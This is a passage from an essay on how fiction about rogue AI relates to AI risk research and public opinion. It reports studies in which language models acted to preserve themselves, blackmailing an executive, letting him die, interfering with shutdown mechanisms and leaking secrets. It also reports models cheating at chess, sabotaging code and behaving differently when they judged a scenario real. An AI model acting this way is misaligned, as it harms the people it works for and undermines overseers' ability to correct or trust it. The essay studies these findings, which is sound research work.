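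Thorstad's ingenious reply is to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine others, the best state falls inside Dreamland in 91 shuffles out of 100. So if counting states predicts behaviour, people can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But a clever agent might see through the trick, in which case counting states is also a poor guide to what it will do about shutdown.

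He also doubts that we can learn anything about trained values from shuffled ones. Someone who wants to help an old lady across the road could in theory have wanted to rob her, but adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes does not make that person more likely to be a criminal. This is a strong objection to arguments that count possible values, but it works only if training gives machines reasonably good values, as upbringing does for most people, and that is the point in dispute.

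The most careful reply so far, Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), only partly answers earlier papers by Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow. Gallow argues that a machine wanting to keep its options open might not want to disempower humanity, since this would leave it fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, and proves that agents with unknown goals tend to prefer one situation to another if it offers everything the other does and more. Staying on usually meets this condition, because a running machine can always choose to do nothing and so loses no options.

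Most real choices aren't so simple, because each option closes off something. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two buttons. One button removes a single outcome of the agent's choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other makes one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the rest.

| Agent's tastes | Value of removing one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
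|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 3/12, or 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which button gives an agent more power, in a sense that predicts its choice, therefore depends on the agent's tastes. But both agents would want the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts most about machines with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little about machines in a world with many other agents, where grabbing power is risky and requires sacrifices. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

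Tarsney treats goals as random to represent complete ignorance of them. Thorstad's objection about shuffled values applies here too, because developers know something about what they have trained. The critics have shown that the usefulness of power does not by itself lead to catastrophe, but not that the danger is small. The size of the danger depends on how well training works and how much power a machine could gain, and philosophy alone cannot settle either question.

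### Danger without hatred

Much of Clarke's portrayal of HAL is consistent with these arguments. HAL acts to protect its mission and has nearly absolute power aboard Discovery, the situation in which Tarsney's theory is most predictive. It kills without ill will, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly attributes the disasters it describes to AIs that pursue their goals without being malicious "like a fictional villain". HAL's dread of unconsciousness is less essential. Bostrom points out that software that can copy itself may not care whether a particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goals carries on.

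Wounded pride, Kubrick's explanation for HAL's behavior in *2001*, does not work as a general prediction, because a machine need not mind being wrong. But even a machine without pride could have a reason to insist that a mistake was human, since people are quicker to switch off a computer they have stopped trusting.

The Core's quiet exploitation of human brains is also plausible. Bostrom remarks that people are certainly physical resources and might be threats. The first is roughly why the Core uses them, and the second is roughly why the Volatiles want to get rid of them. The Ultimates' readiness to give way to a greater mind makes sense, even for creatures that value survival, if that mind would pursue what they want. Unlike Good's selfish machine, an unselfish one would mainly want its successor to share its goals.

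Revenge is a less plausible motive for a machine. It makes sense for Čapek's Robots, because Čapek was thinking of workers, but a machine gains nothing from punishing people for what they have already done. Omohundro allowed one exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent might make itself value retribution, even when carrying it out harms the agent, and let others see this so that they would be afraid to harm it. But this works only while there is someone to deter, and none of the survivors in Ellison's story can threaten AM.

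## Whether AI systems behave like the machines in the stories

Language models can now read email, use other software and work on a task for hours, so researchers can test them in roughly HAL's position. They give a model a goal, let it discover a plan to replace it or switch it off, and leave it a harmful way to prevent this. In 2025 several leading models chose the harmful option most of the time. Newer models mostly refuse, at least in the best-known test. The older models' behavior is harder to explain, because their training data included many stories about machines that fight to stay on, and the models may have been imitating those stories.

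### An email agent with a deadline

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, from Anthropic and several other institutions, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 language models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would wipe it that afternoon and install a different model, and that Kyle was having an affair. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the study, the researchers also discouraged less harmful responses by including emails which indicated that the other decision makers were unavailable and that writing to them would change nothing.

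Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but all 16 did at least some of the time. The researchers counted a case only if a language model classified the message as blackmail and an automatic check found the right address and threatening words.

Another scenario comes even closer to *2001*. Kyle is trapped in a hot server room that is running out of oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post named after the study, reproduces the results for both scenarios. These are the five models in the study's main blackmail chart, with 100 runs for each figure:

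| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Let Kyle die |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 94% |

On average, the ten models in the server-room test let Kyle die in about 59 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did so in 100 runs, although that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

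DeepSeek-R1 let Kyle die more often than it blackmailed him, which seems odd. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) quotes the model's reasoning that cancelling the alert was severe but guaranteed that Kyle could not carry out the wipe. Kyle could have ignored a blackmail threat. But the server-room story is also much harder to believe, and the model may have been more willing to let him die if it treated the story as fiction.

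### What the models seemed to be protecting

In the control runs, where nothing threatened the models or their goals, none of them blackmailed anyone, and the only leak of confidential information came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. So neither simple malice nor access to email tools alone explains the harmful behavior in the other runs.

In the worked example about HAL, two things could outweigh the crew's lives: the expected loss to the mission (pM) and the value HAL put on continuing to operate for its own sake (s). The study tried to separate these motives. In a corporate espionage test, an apparent competitor asked the model for secret plans. Sharing them would serve the model's assigned goal but hurt its employer. The researchers made clear that the model would not be replaced for refusing and would gain no standing by helping, so s gave it no reason to leak. All 16 models leaked documents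 at least occasionally. Salib gives rates from 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the Gemini models.

Other versions kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. The model had no explicit goal, and its replacement would be more capable and share its aims completely. Disconnection should not have set back the mission, yet the models still did harm at high rates. This looks like attachment to staying on, though Claude Opus 4 may still have been protecting its goal. It wrote that it could not verify the claim about its successor and that a wipe would end its ability to pursue its mandate.

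Salib acknowledges that the written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model's account of its thinking may not match what produced the act. He thinks the contrast with the control runs is enough to call the acts purposeful in a behaviourist sense, without claiming that the models have experiences. As Dennett did with HAL, he compares the acts with what a court would look for as evidence of a guilty mind.

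### How much an invented company can show

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes the researchers' warning that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. Real work usually offers other options, such as asking a colleague or raising an objection. The researchers also suspected a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's advice that a gun on stage in an early act should go off later. They had placed a few important facts side by side in the emails, so the affair may have looked like something the model was meant to use.

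Models may also recognise when they are being tested. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed far more often in the runs where it decided the situation was real. Salib concludes that models might behave worse in the real world than in the laboratory. That worry is reasonable, but the researchers did not randomly assign what the model believed, so the details that made a run seem real may also have made blackmail seem more useful.

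When the study came out, its authors knew of no such case in real use. *Good Models, Bad Choices* presents the results as corner cases and the skill needed to produce them as somewhat reassuring. This becomes less reassuring as companies use more agents. If comparable circumstances arose once in a million working sessions, a company that ran ten million sessions a year would meet them about ten times a year.

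Simpler tests don't involve blackmail. The research group Palisade gave models a task and a mechanism that could shut them down before they finished it. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that some models interfered with the mechanism, in one case in up to 97 per cent of runs despite explicit instructions not to. The paper also describes a test in which a model judges whether to upgrade some software, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The model shows bias if it objects to the cost of switching only when it would be replaced. This test is fairer than the blackmail one because replacing software can be expensive, so a model might object honestly.

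### Newer models and a famous test

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's version of the test, according to *Teaching Claude why*. Other companies' models have improved too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios in June on models from several developers. The models refused the espionage outright and mostly refused or hedged on the blackmail.

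These results are better than most people would have predicted in 2025, but the scenarios are now famous, and newer models may have been trained on text about them. Developers can also train models on invented situations much like those in the test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. *Narration-of-Thought* therefore calls for harder and less public scenarios.

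Some of the failures that remain look less like HAL's. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers while working as agents. People who expect a machine to fight for its life may not notice a failure as undramatic as mislabelling.

Developers' safety reports, known as system cards, give mixed evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit. In its later report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and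 that readers should weigh this absence alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested.

### A goal or a familiar plot

The study suggested that the models had reasoned that harm was the best way to achieve their goals. If so, a model resists replacement for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot.

The alternative starts with how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Post-training then uses examples and feedback to make it a helpful assistant. A pretrained model given the opening of a thriller will continue it as a thriller. The Kyle emails contain a threatened machine, a guilty secret and a deadline. If post-training never covered anything similar, the model may write what usually comes next in such a story, with itself as the machine.

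The control runs are consistent with both explanations. When nothing threatens the model's goal, it has no reason to blackmail anyone to protect it, and there is also no story about a threatened machine for it to continue. The written reasoning fits both explanations too, because villains in novels also weigh risks and talk about necessity.

Some misbehaviour fits the first explanation better. *Good Models, Bad Choices* reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated 88 per cent of the time in a test match against a chess program. The model seems simply to have pursued a win by any available means. Nobody had threatened to switch it off, and cheating at chess is not a standard plot in films about rebellious AI.

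Alexander Turner, whose mathematics of power-seeking Thorstad had criticised, took the other explanation further. Writing under his forum name, TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, suggested that text about badly behaved AI could teach models to behave badly:

1. People write that powerful AIs will probably deceive their makers and resist shutdown.
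2. Developers include this writing in the text they use for pretraining.
3. The model learns to expect such behaviour from AIs.
4. Post-training tells the model that it is an AI.
5. In a situation that resembles the writing, the model does what it expects an AI to do.

Step 1 includes researchers' warnings as well as fiction, so Bostrom's papers could contribute along with *The Terminator*. Step 5 is the most doubtful, because a model can learn about a behaviour without adopting it, just as people can read crime novels without committing crimes. Turner himself called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

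### Changing what a model has read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled experiment on this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Each version was far smaller than the leading commercial models and cost about $35,000 to train. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable descriptions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

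The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable answer and a misaligned one that would help an AI keep its goals, gain power or stay switched on. In one question, the model is designing its own successor, much as in Good's intelligence explosion, and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The team left the rest out of the documents to test whether any effect would spread to them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

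| What the model read about AI | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(For the last column, the instructions also told each model to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

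The second row is the best direct evidence for Turner's suggestion. Removing ordinary writing about AI made misaligned answers less common, so that writing had been causing some of them. Adding good examples reduced them far more, and the benefit extended to situations the documents had not covered. Adding the examples also lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by up to 4 percentage points.

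The evidence that extra bad examples do harm is weaker. The examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the covered questions and had no effect on the others. Random guessing would produce 50 per cent, so a score of 45 or 51 per cent shows hardly any preference. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each version, which makes small differences harder to trust.

After post-training, the model with extra bad examples gave misaligned answers 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. But when the team added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate of misaligned answers rose to between 67 and 74 per cent, and it was still about 42 per cent after post-training. Stories about murderous computers are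 scattered throughout the web, so ordinary pretraining is probably closer to the first case.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from fiction, because the filter removed novels, news and safety research together. It also measured answers to multiple-choice questions, and these small models could not have run a company's email or used it to blackmail anyone.

Tice and colleagues separately tested fiction about kind AIs by rewriting public-domain stories to include them. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. Most of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from such a story to the design of its successor.

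### Anthropic's case against science fiction

Anthropic later tried something similar on much more capable models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly used two Claude models whose pretraining had ended before the blackmail study came out, so their pretraining data could not have discussed it.

Anthropic's researchers asked why Claude 4 had blackmailed people, and concluded that post-training had left a gap. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, with no practice at using tools as an agent. They think the model in the Kyle scenario read the prompt as the beginning of "a dramatic story" and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In a firmer public statement, the company attributed the behaviour primarily to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving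 itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

One experiment changed only the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude. If the model were reasoning only from its assigned goal, the name should have made no difference. This is better evidence that the model had learned a role than that the role came from science fiction. Post-training had taught the model to associate the name Claude with good behaviour, and it may have lost some of that training's effect under another name, whatever the source of the misbehaviour.

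The researchers also trained models on new, clearly fictional stories in which AIs acted in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They narrated the AI's reasons and state of mind, including how it set boundaries and handled criticism of itself. Training on these stories and on documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training by reward.

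Anthropic's stories worked much better than the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*. This might be because Anthropic's models were more capable, or because its stories focused on how the AI made decisions. Kutasov and colleagues do not know what made the stories work, and say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

Other kinds of training helped as much or more without any new stories about AI. The following figures are averages over three tests, including the one for blackmail:

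- Examples in which an AI refused to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3 per cent.
- Conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas did at least as well as the best of these refusals, with a small fraction of the text.

The success of training on good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused the bad behaviour, because teaching a model to reason about ethics seems to help wherever the behaviour came from. A direct test of the company's claim would require pretraining a capable model on text without hostile machines and then giving it Kyle's emails. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest so far, but it was too small for that test.

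Older evidence suggests that post-training can also contribute to misbehaviour. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that more training on human feedback made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Anthropic, by contrast, found that a reduced version of its own post-training slightly lowered misbehaviour. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Perez and colleagues used questionnaires on earlier models, but they make it risky to blame pretraining for every case.

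### When a role and a goal produce the same act

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* asks a small model to choose between keeping a system running and stopping it, and cautions that a preference for keeping it on does not demonstrate a motive to survive. The same caution applies to blackmail, since a model could write the same threat whether it is playing a role or acting on a real motive. If it can carry out the threat, the victim is no safer in the first case.

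The difference matters more for predicting what a model will do next. If a model is playing a role, the behaviour should weaken when someone changes cues such as the AI's name or the style of the emails, whereas a model pursuing a goal should persist and find new methods when the old ones fail. The effect of Claude's name suggests a role, while the espionage and the cheating at chess look more like the pursuit of a goal. Models are probably doing both, since a model playing a ruthless agent will also reason about how such an agent gets what it wants.

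Training can also push a model into a role that nobody intended. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on training tasks then misbehaved more widely. The wider misbehaviour disappeared after the researchers used documents to break the association between cheating and being bad. The models seem to have learned from human writing what cheats are like as people, and to have behaved accordingly.

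None of these models was a superintelligence. Their plans were crude, and the researchers could read them. A far more capable machine might find a harmless way to keep its job, or a harmful one that looked harmless. It might also draw on different stories. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, worries that the problem could become much worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because human writing is far more negative about those than about helpful assistants. A model could then pass every test as an assistant but behave differently once it concluded that it was a superhuman AI.

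## What the stories did to public expectations

Researchers can't filter HAL out of what a whole country has seen and read, as Tice and colleagues could with a language model's training data. Most people know something of *The Terminator*, including people who have never watched it, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Researchers instead rely on surveys, which show who holds which fears but seldom why, and on experiments, which can identify a cause but usually a small one, such as a headline or a picture.

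### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge sorted the themes of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four pairs, each made up of a hope and a matching fear. A hope tends to become a fear when people lose control of the machines.

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI lets people live much longer, but they may lose their identity along the way.
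- **Ease and obsolescence.** AI frees people from work, and then nobody needs them.
- **Gratification and alienation.** AI satisfies people's desires so well that they stop needing one another.
- **Dominance and uprising.** AI gives its owners power over others, then turns against them.

HAL belongs mostly to the last pair, although nobody built it to dominate anyone. Its makers wanted ease, in the form of a ship that largely ran itself, and the crew lost control because HAL did so much of the work. The TechnoCore fits nearly all the pairs. Its farcasters offer ease, its cruciforms offer immortality but take away part of the wearer's mind, and its disguised invasion is an uprising that most of its victims blame on somebody else. Kurzweil's books centre on immortality. Unusually, he treats the matching fear, that people will become more machine than human, as part of the benefit.

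The scheme has no obvious place for a machine that does damage by carrying out its instructions, like Wiener's bottle factory, because "uprising" suggests a machine that has turned against people. A survey built on the four pairs therefore could not show whether the public worries about machines that do damage by following instructions.

### What people in Britain had heard

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned the pairs into eight statements and surveyed the British public about them, using an online panel of 1,078 people and weighting the answers to match the population. Respondents who knew of AI said whether they had met each idea in the media or in conversation. They then rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated separately how likely it was to come true. The table counts only strong answers, from 1 to 3 for concern and from 8 to 10 for excitement or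 likelihood.

| AI might... | Had heard this | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| let us live for ever (immortality) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| replace people in jobs and relationships (obsolescence) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
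| make us prefer its company to people's (alienation) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| strengthen our military with smarter weapons (dominance) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Two of the four hopes worried more people than they excited. The "perfect friend" statement describes nothing bad, yet nearly three times as many were concerned as excited.

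The label "uprising" is more dramatic than the statement behind the figures, which was only that computers might become more powerful than people. Turing expected this in 1951 without any rebellion, and someone could have agreed with the statement without thinking of Skynet.

The survey also gives little sign that people had particular films in mind. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, two named *The Terminator*, and nobody named *2001*. Among people with lower incomes and less education, 39 per cent had heard of the idea of an uprising, against 47 per cent of better-off respondents. The gap surprised Cave and colleagues. One might expect the reverse, because British tabloids often put a picture of the Terminator's metal skeleton beside harmless news about AI. More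 men than women knew the idea, and Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because publishers and studios have long aimed science fiction at boys. That is plausible, but respondents were not asked what they had read or watched.

### Do science-fiction viewers fear AI more?

In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues began a survey of 1,936 American adults by asking what first came to mind about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Thirty-five people named *The Terminator* or Skynet and ten named HAL or *2001*, while 554 mentioned robots. Those who mentioned science fiction were no more hostile to AI than other people of similar background.

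The team interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Repeat interviews are better evidence than a single survey because they show whose opinions changed. How often people watched science fiction did not on its own predict any change in their support for AI. However, people who followed technology news almost daily became more favourable to AI than those who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

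Science fiction made a difference only in combination with other habits. In the fitted model, each step up in viewing, on a scale from rarely to nearly every day, changed later support by

0.02 + 0.06n − 0.09t,

where n is how often a person follows technology news and t how often they talk about technology, each running from 0 to 3. For someone who reads the news daily but hardly ever discusses it, the result is +0.20. For someone who talks about technology every day and ignores the news, it is −0.25. At the sample's average values, the two influences cancel almost exactly. News coverage of AI at the time was mostly favourable, so it may have helped viewers to see the appealing side of the films, while friends perhaps preferred to talk about the killings. These combinations added less than one percentage point to the share of differences in opinion that the model could explain, so they are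 a small part of the story.

After accounting for education, income, sex and other differences, the 2022 analysis found that the link between being a science-fiction fan and supporting AI development was too weak to distinguish from chance. Simple comparisons can give a different impression because fans differ from other people in many ways, some of which are associated with liking technology. A University of Delaware release quotes Brewer as finding fans "particularly favorable" to developing AI, which he thought fascinating given how films portray it.

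*Artists or art thieves* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of 1,035 Americans, found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI-made art and also more likely to believe that image generators would take jobs. Perhaps they expect more of AI, both good and bad. This suggests that whether people are more or less afraid may be the wrong thing to measure. Pintér (2026), in a review of research on AI and robots in science fiction, similarly concludes that the genre's effect on public opinion is "not linear" and depends heavily on context.

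### Killer robots and frightening pictures

Experiments can separate cause from correlation because participants are randomly assigned what they see. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, published an experiment about weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to scare people.

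Their summary on Good Authority describes a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Half said which science-fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons. The other half gave their views first, so they had not just been reminded of the films. The researchers also varied whether the questions said "killer robots" or "autonomous weapons". Neither the order nor the wording had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen many science-fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, and being reminded of the films strengthened opposition only among the keenest viewers.

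Carpenter concluded elsewhere that people fear killer robots because of the machines themselves, not the name, though she thought the name did affect how the media covered the campaign. The experiment supports her view that the name doesn't cause the fear. It is weaker evidence about films, because a reminder can only bring back what someone has already absorbed. If decades of cinema had made all 1,000 participants a little more nervous, both halves of the sample would have been equally affected, and comparing them would not have revealed it. The result for keen viewers could instead overstate the influence of films, because only the reminder was assigned at random. People choose their own films, and those who already worried about robots may have watched more of them.

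In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021) showed Americans a short text that presented AI as either a tool of progress or a Pandora's box. The text came with a picture of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs, or with no picture. The text changed people's support for AI, but the pictures alone did not. The pairing seems to have mattered, though. Brewer and colleagues (2022) report that support was lowest among people who saw the Pandora's box text with the menacing machines, and highest among those who saw the hopeful text with friendly ones. A tabloid's picture of a metal skeleton may therefore do little harm beside a story about better cancer scans, but more beside one about AI escaping control.

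### Easy to picture, hard to believe

A story can make a future easy to imagine without making anyone expect it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student thought would really happen.

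The students easily described bad futures, such as wars against robots and machine dictatorships, and about a third just named a film and left the interviewer to fill in the rest. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, often little more than better healthcare, robots that wash the dishes and homes that obey spoken commands. One student remarked, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them.

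Few students took the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it was entirely unrealistic, while most of the rest thought it exaggerated a real problem for dramatic effect. They tended to place the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. A few reacted against the pessimism by becoming more hopeful about AI.

Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the two kinds of answer an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of good stories about good futures. The few hopeful examples that came up were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, and not Banks's Culture, which would be an obvious candidate. Their explanation is reasonable but may be incomplete. Even people who know many utopian stories might find a good society harder to describe than a catastrophe, because it needs many things to go right rather than one thing to go wrong. The sample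 of sixty students in one city also can't represent the public.

The researchers held half the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and half in 2024 and 2025. The students interviewed later drew less on films and more on their own use of AI, and worried more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. Films may therefore influence expectations most before people can use a technology themselves.

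### Whether extinction stories hide present harms

Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake images and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in which *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar complaint about popular stories.

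Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a claim in this objection through three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening lines on one of three subjects, which were AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms and its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in style.

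Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. That concern rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But this fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. The correction was necessary because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at a threshold of 5 per cent, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false positives on average.

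In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. This is good evidence that worrying about extinction does not make readers worry less about present harms.

The finding is weaker evidence about governments and funders, because participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a parliament that devotes a week to one has a week less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding for individuals but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage, and none of them was fiction.

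If extinction stories crowd out other concerns, it isn't because they move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction mobilised people least in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the end of humanity with their own lives.

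### Opinion in late 2026

Americans are now uneasy about AI. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found more negative than positive views in all five. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

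*The Terminator* was 42 years old by the time of that last figure, so the film can't by itself explain why opinion has been changing. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a survey repeated over several years, found that a growing share of the British public expected AI to be bad for society, even as more people used chatbots and felt they understood AI. "Scary" was still a common word for it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that American views of the field did not improve between 2024 and 2025 either, and that the strongest concern was unintended consequences. If film monsters were the main cause of people's fears, experience of real AI ought to have calmed them. Leading AI scientists and company heads also gave people reason to worry about survival when they signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in 2023.

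Some people blame films for their fear of AI. One person interviewed for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* said, "Because of sci-fi movies I have a fear of AI, maybe this." The speaker was right to hedge, because people often misjudge where their opinions came from.

### Japan and the friendly robot

Another way to look for influence is to compare countries with different stories. Japan is the usual example. Its best-known fictional robots, such as Astro Boy, are friends and protectors. Goode (2018) adds in *Life, but not as we know it* that animism, the belief that objects can have spirits, makes the line between living and lifeless things less sharp there than in the West. Cave and colleagues cite earlier work in which people in Japan and South Korea were much more positive than Westerners about AI as a friend, the idea that troubled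 the British.

A broader comparison fits this theory badly. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Latin Americans grew up with much the same Hollywood films as Europeans, so if those films made Europeans nervous, they should have had the same effect on Latin Americans. Vicsek and Pinter note that studies find Western science fiction influential worldwide, with distinct local traditions showing mainly in certain Asian countries.

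The Asian result isn't good evidence for the theory, because an average for the whole continent combines Japan with countries that have different fiction. Younger populations, faster economic growth or more trust in government might explain the pattern as well as comics about robots do. Fiction may also follow attitudes, since people who already like robots will buy stories about friendly ones. A fairer test would compare people within one country who grew up on different stories, while controlling for age and income.

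### A warning and a joke

Politicians and journalists use machines from films as shorthand for AI. Lancaster University's *Beyond Heaven and Hell* recalls that Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed Terminators". *The AI Story So Far*, a 2017 talk at the re:publica conference in Berlin, complained that reports on AI ethics and safety kept returning to HAL, *The Terminator* and *Minority Report*.

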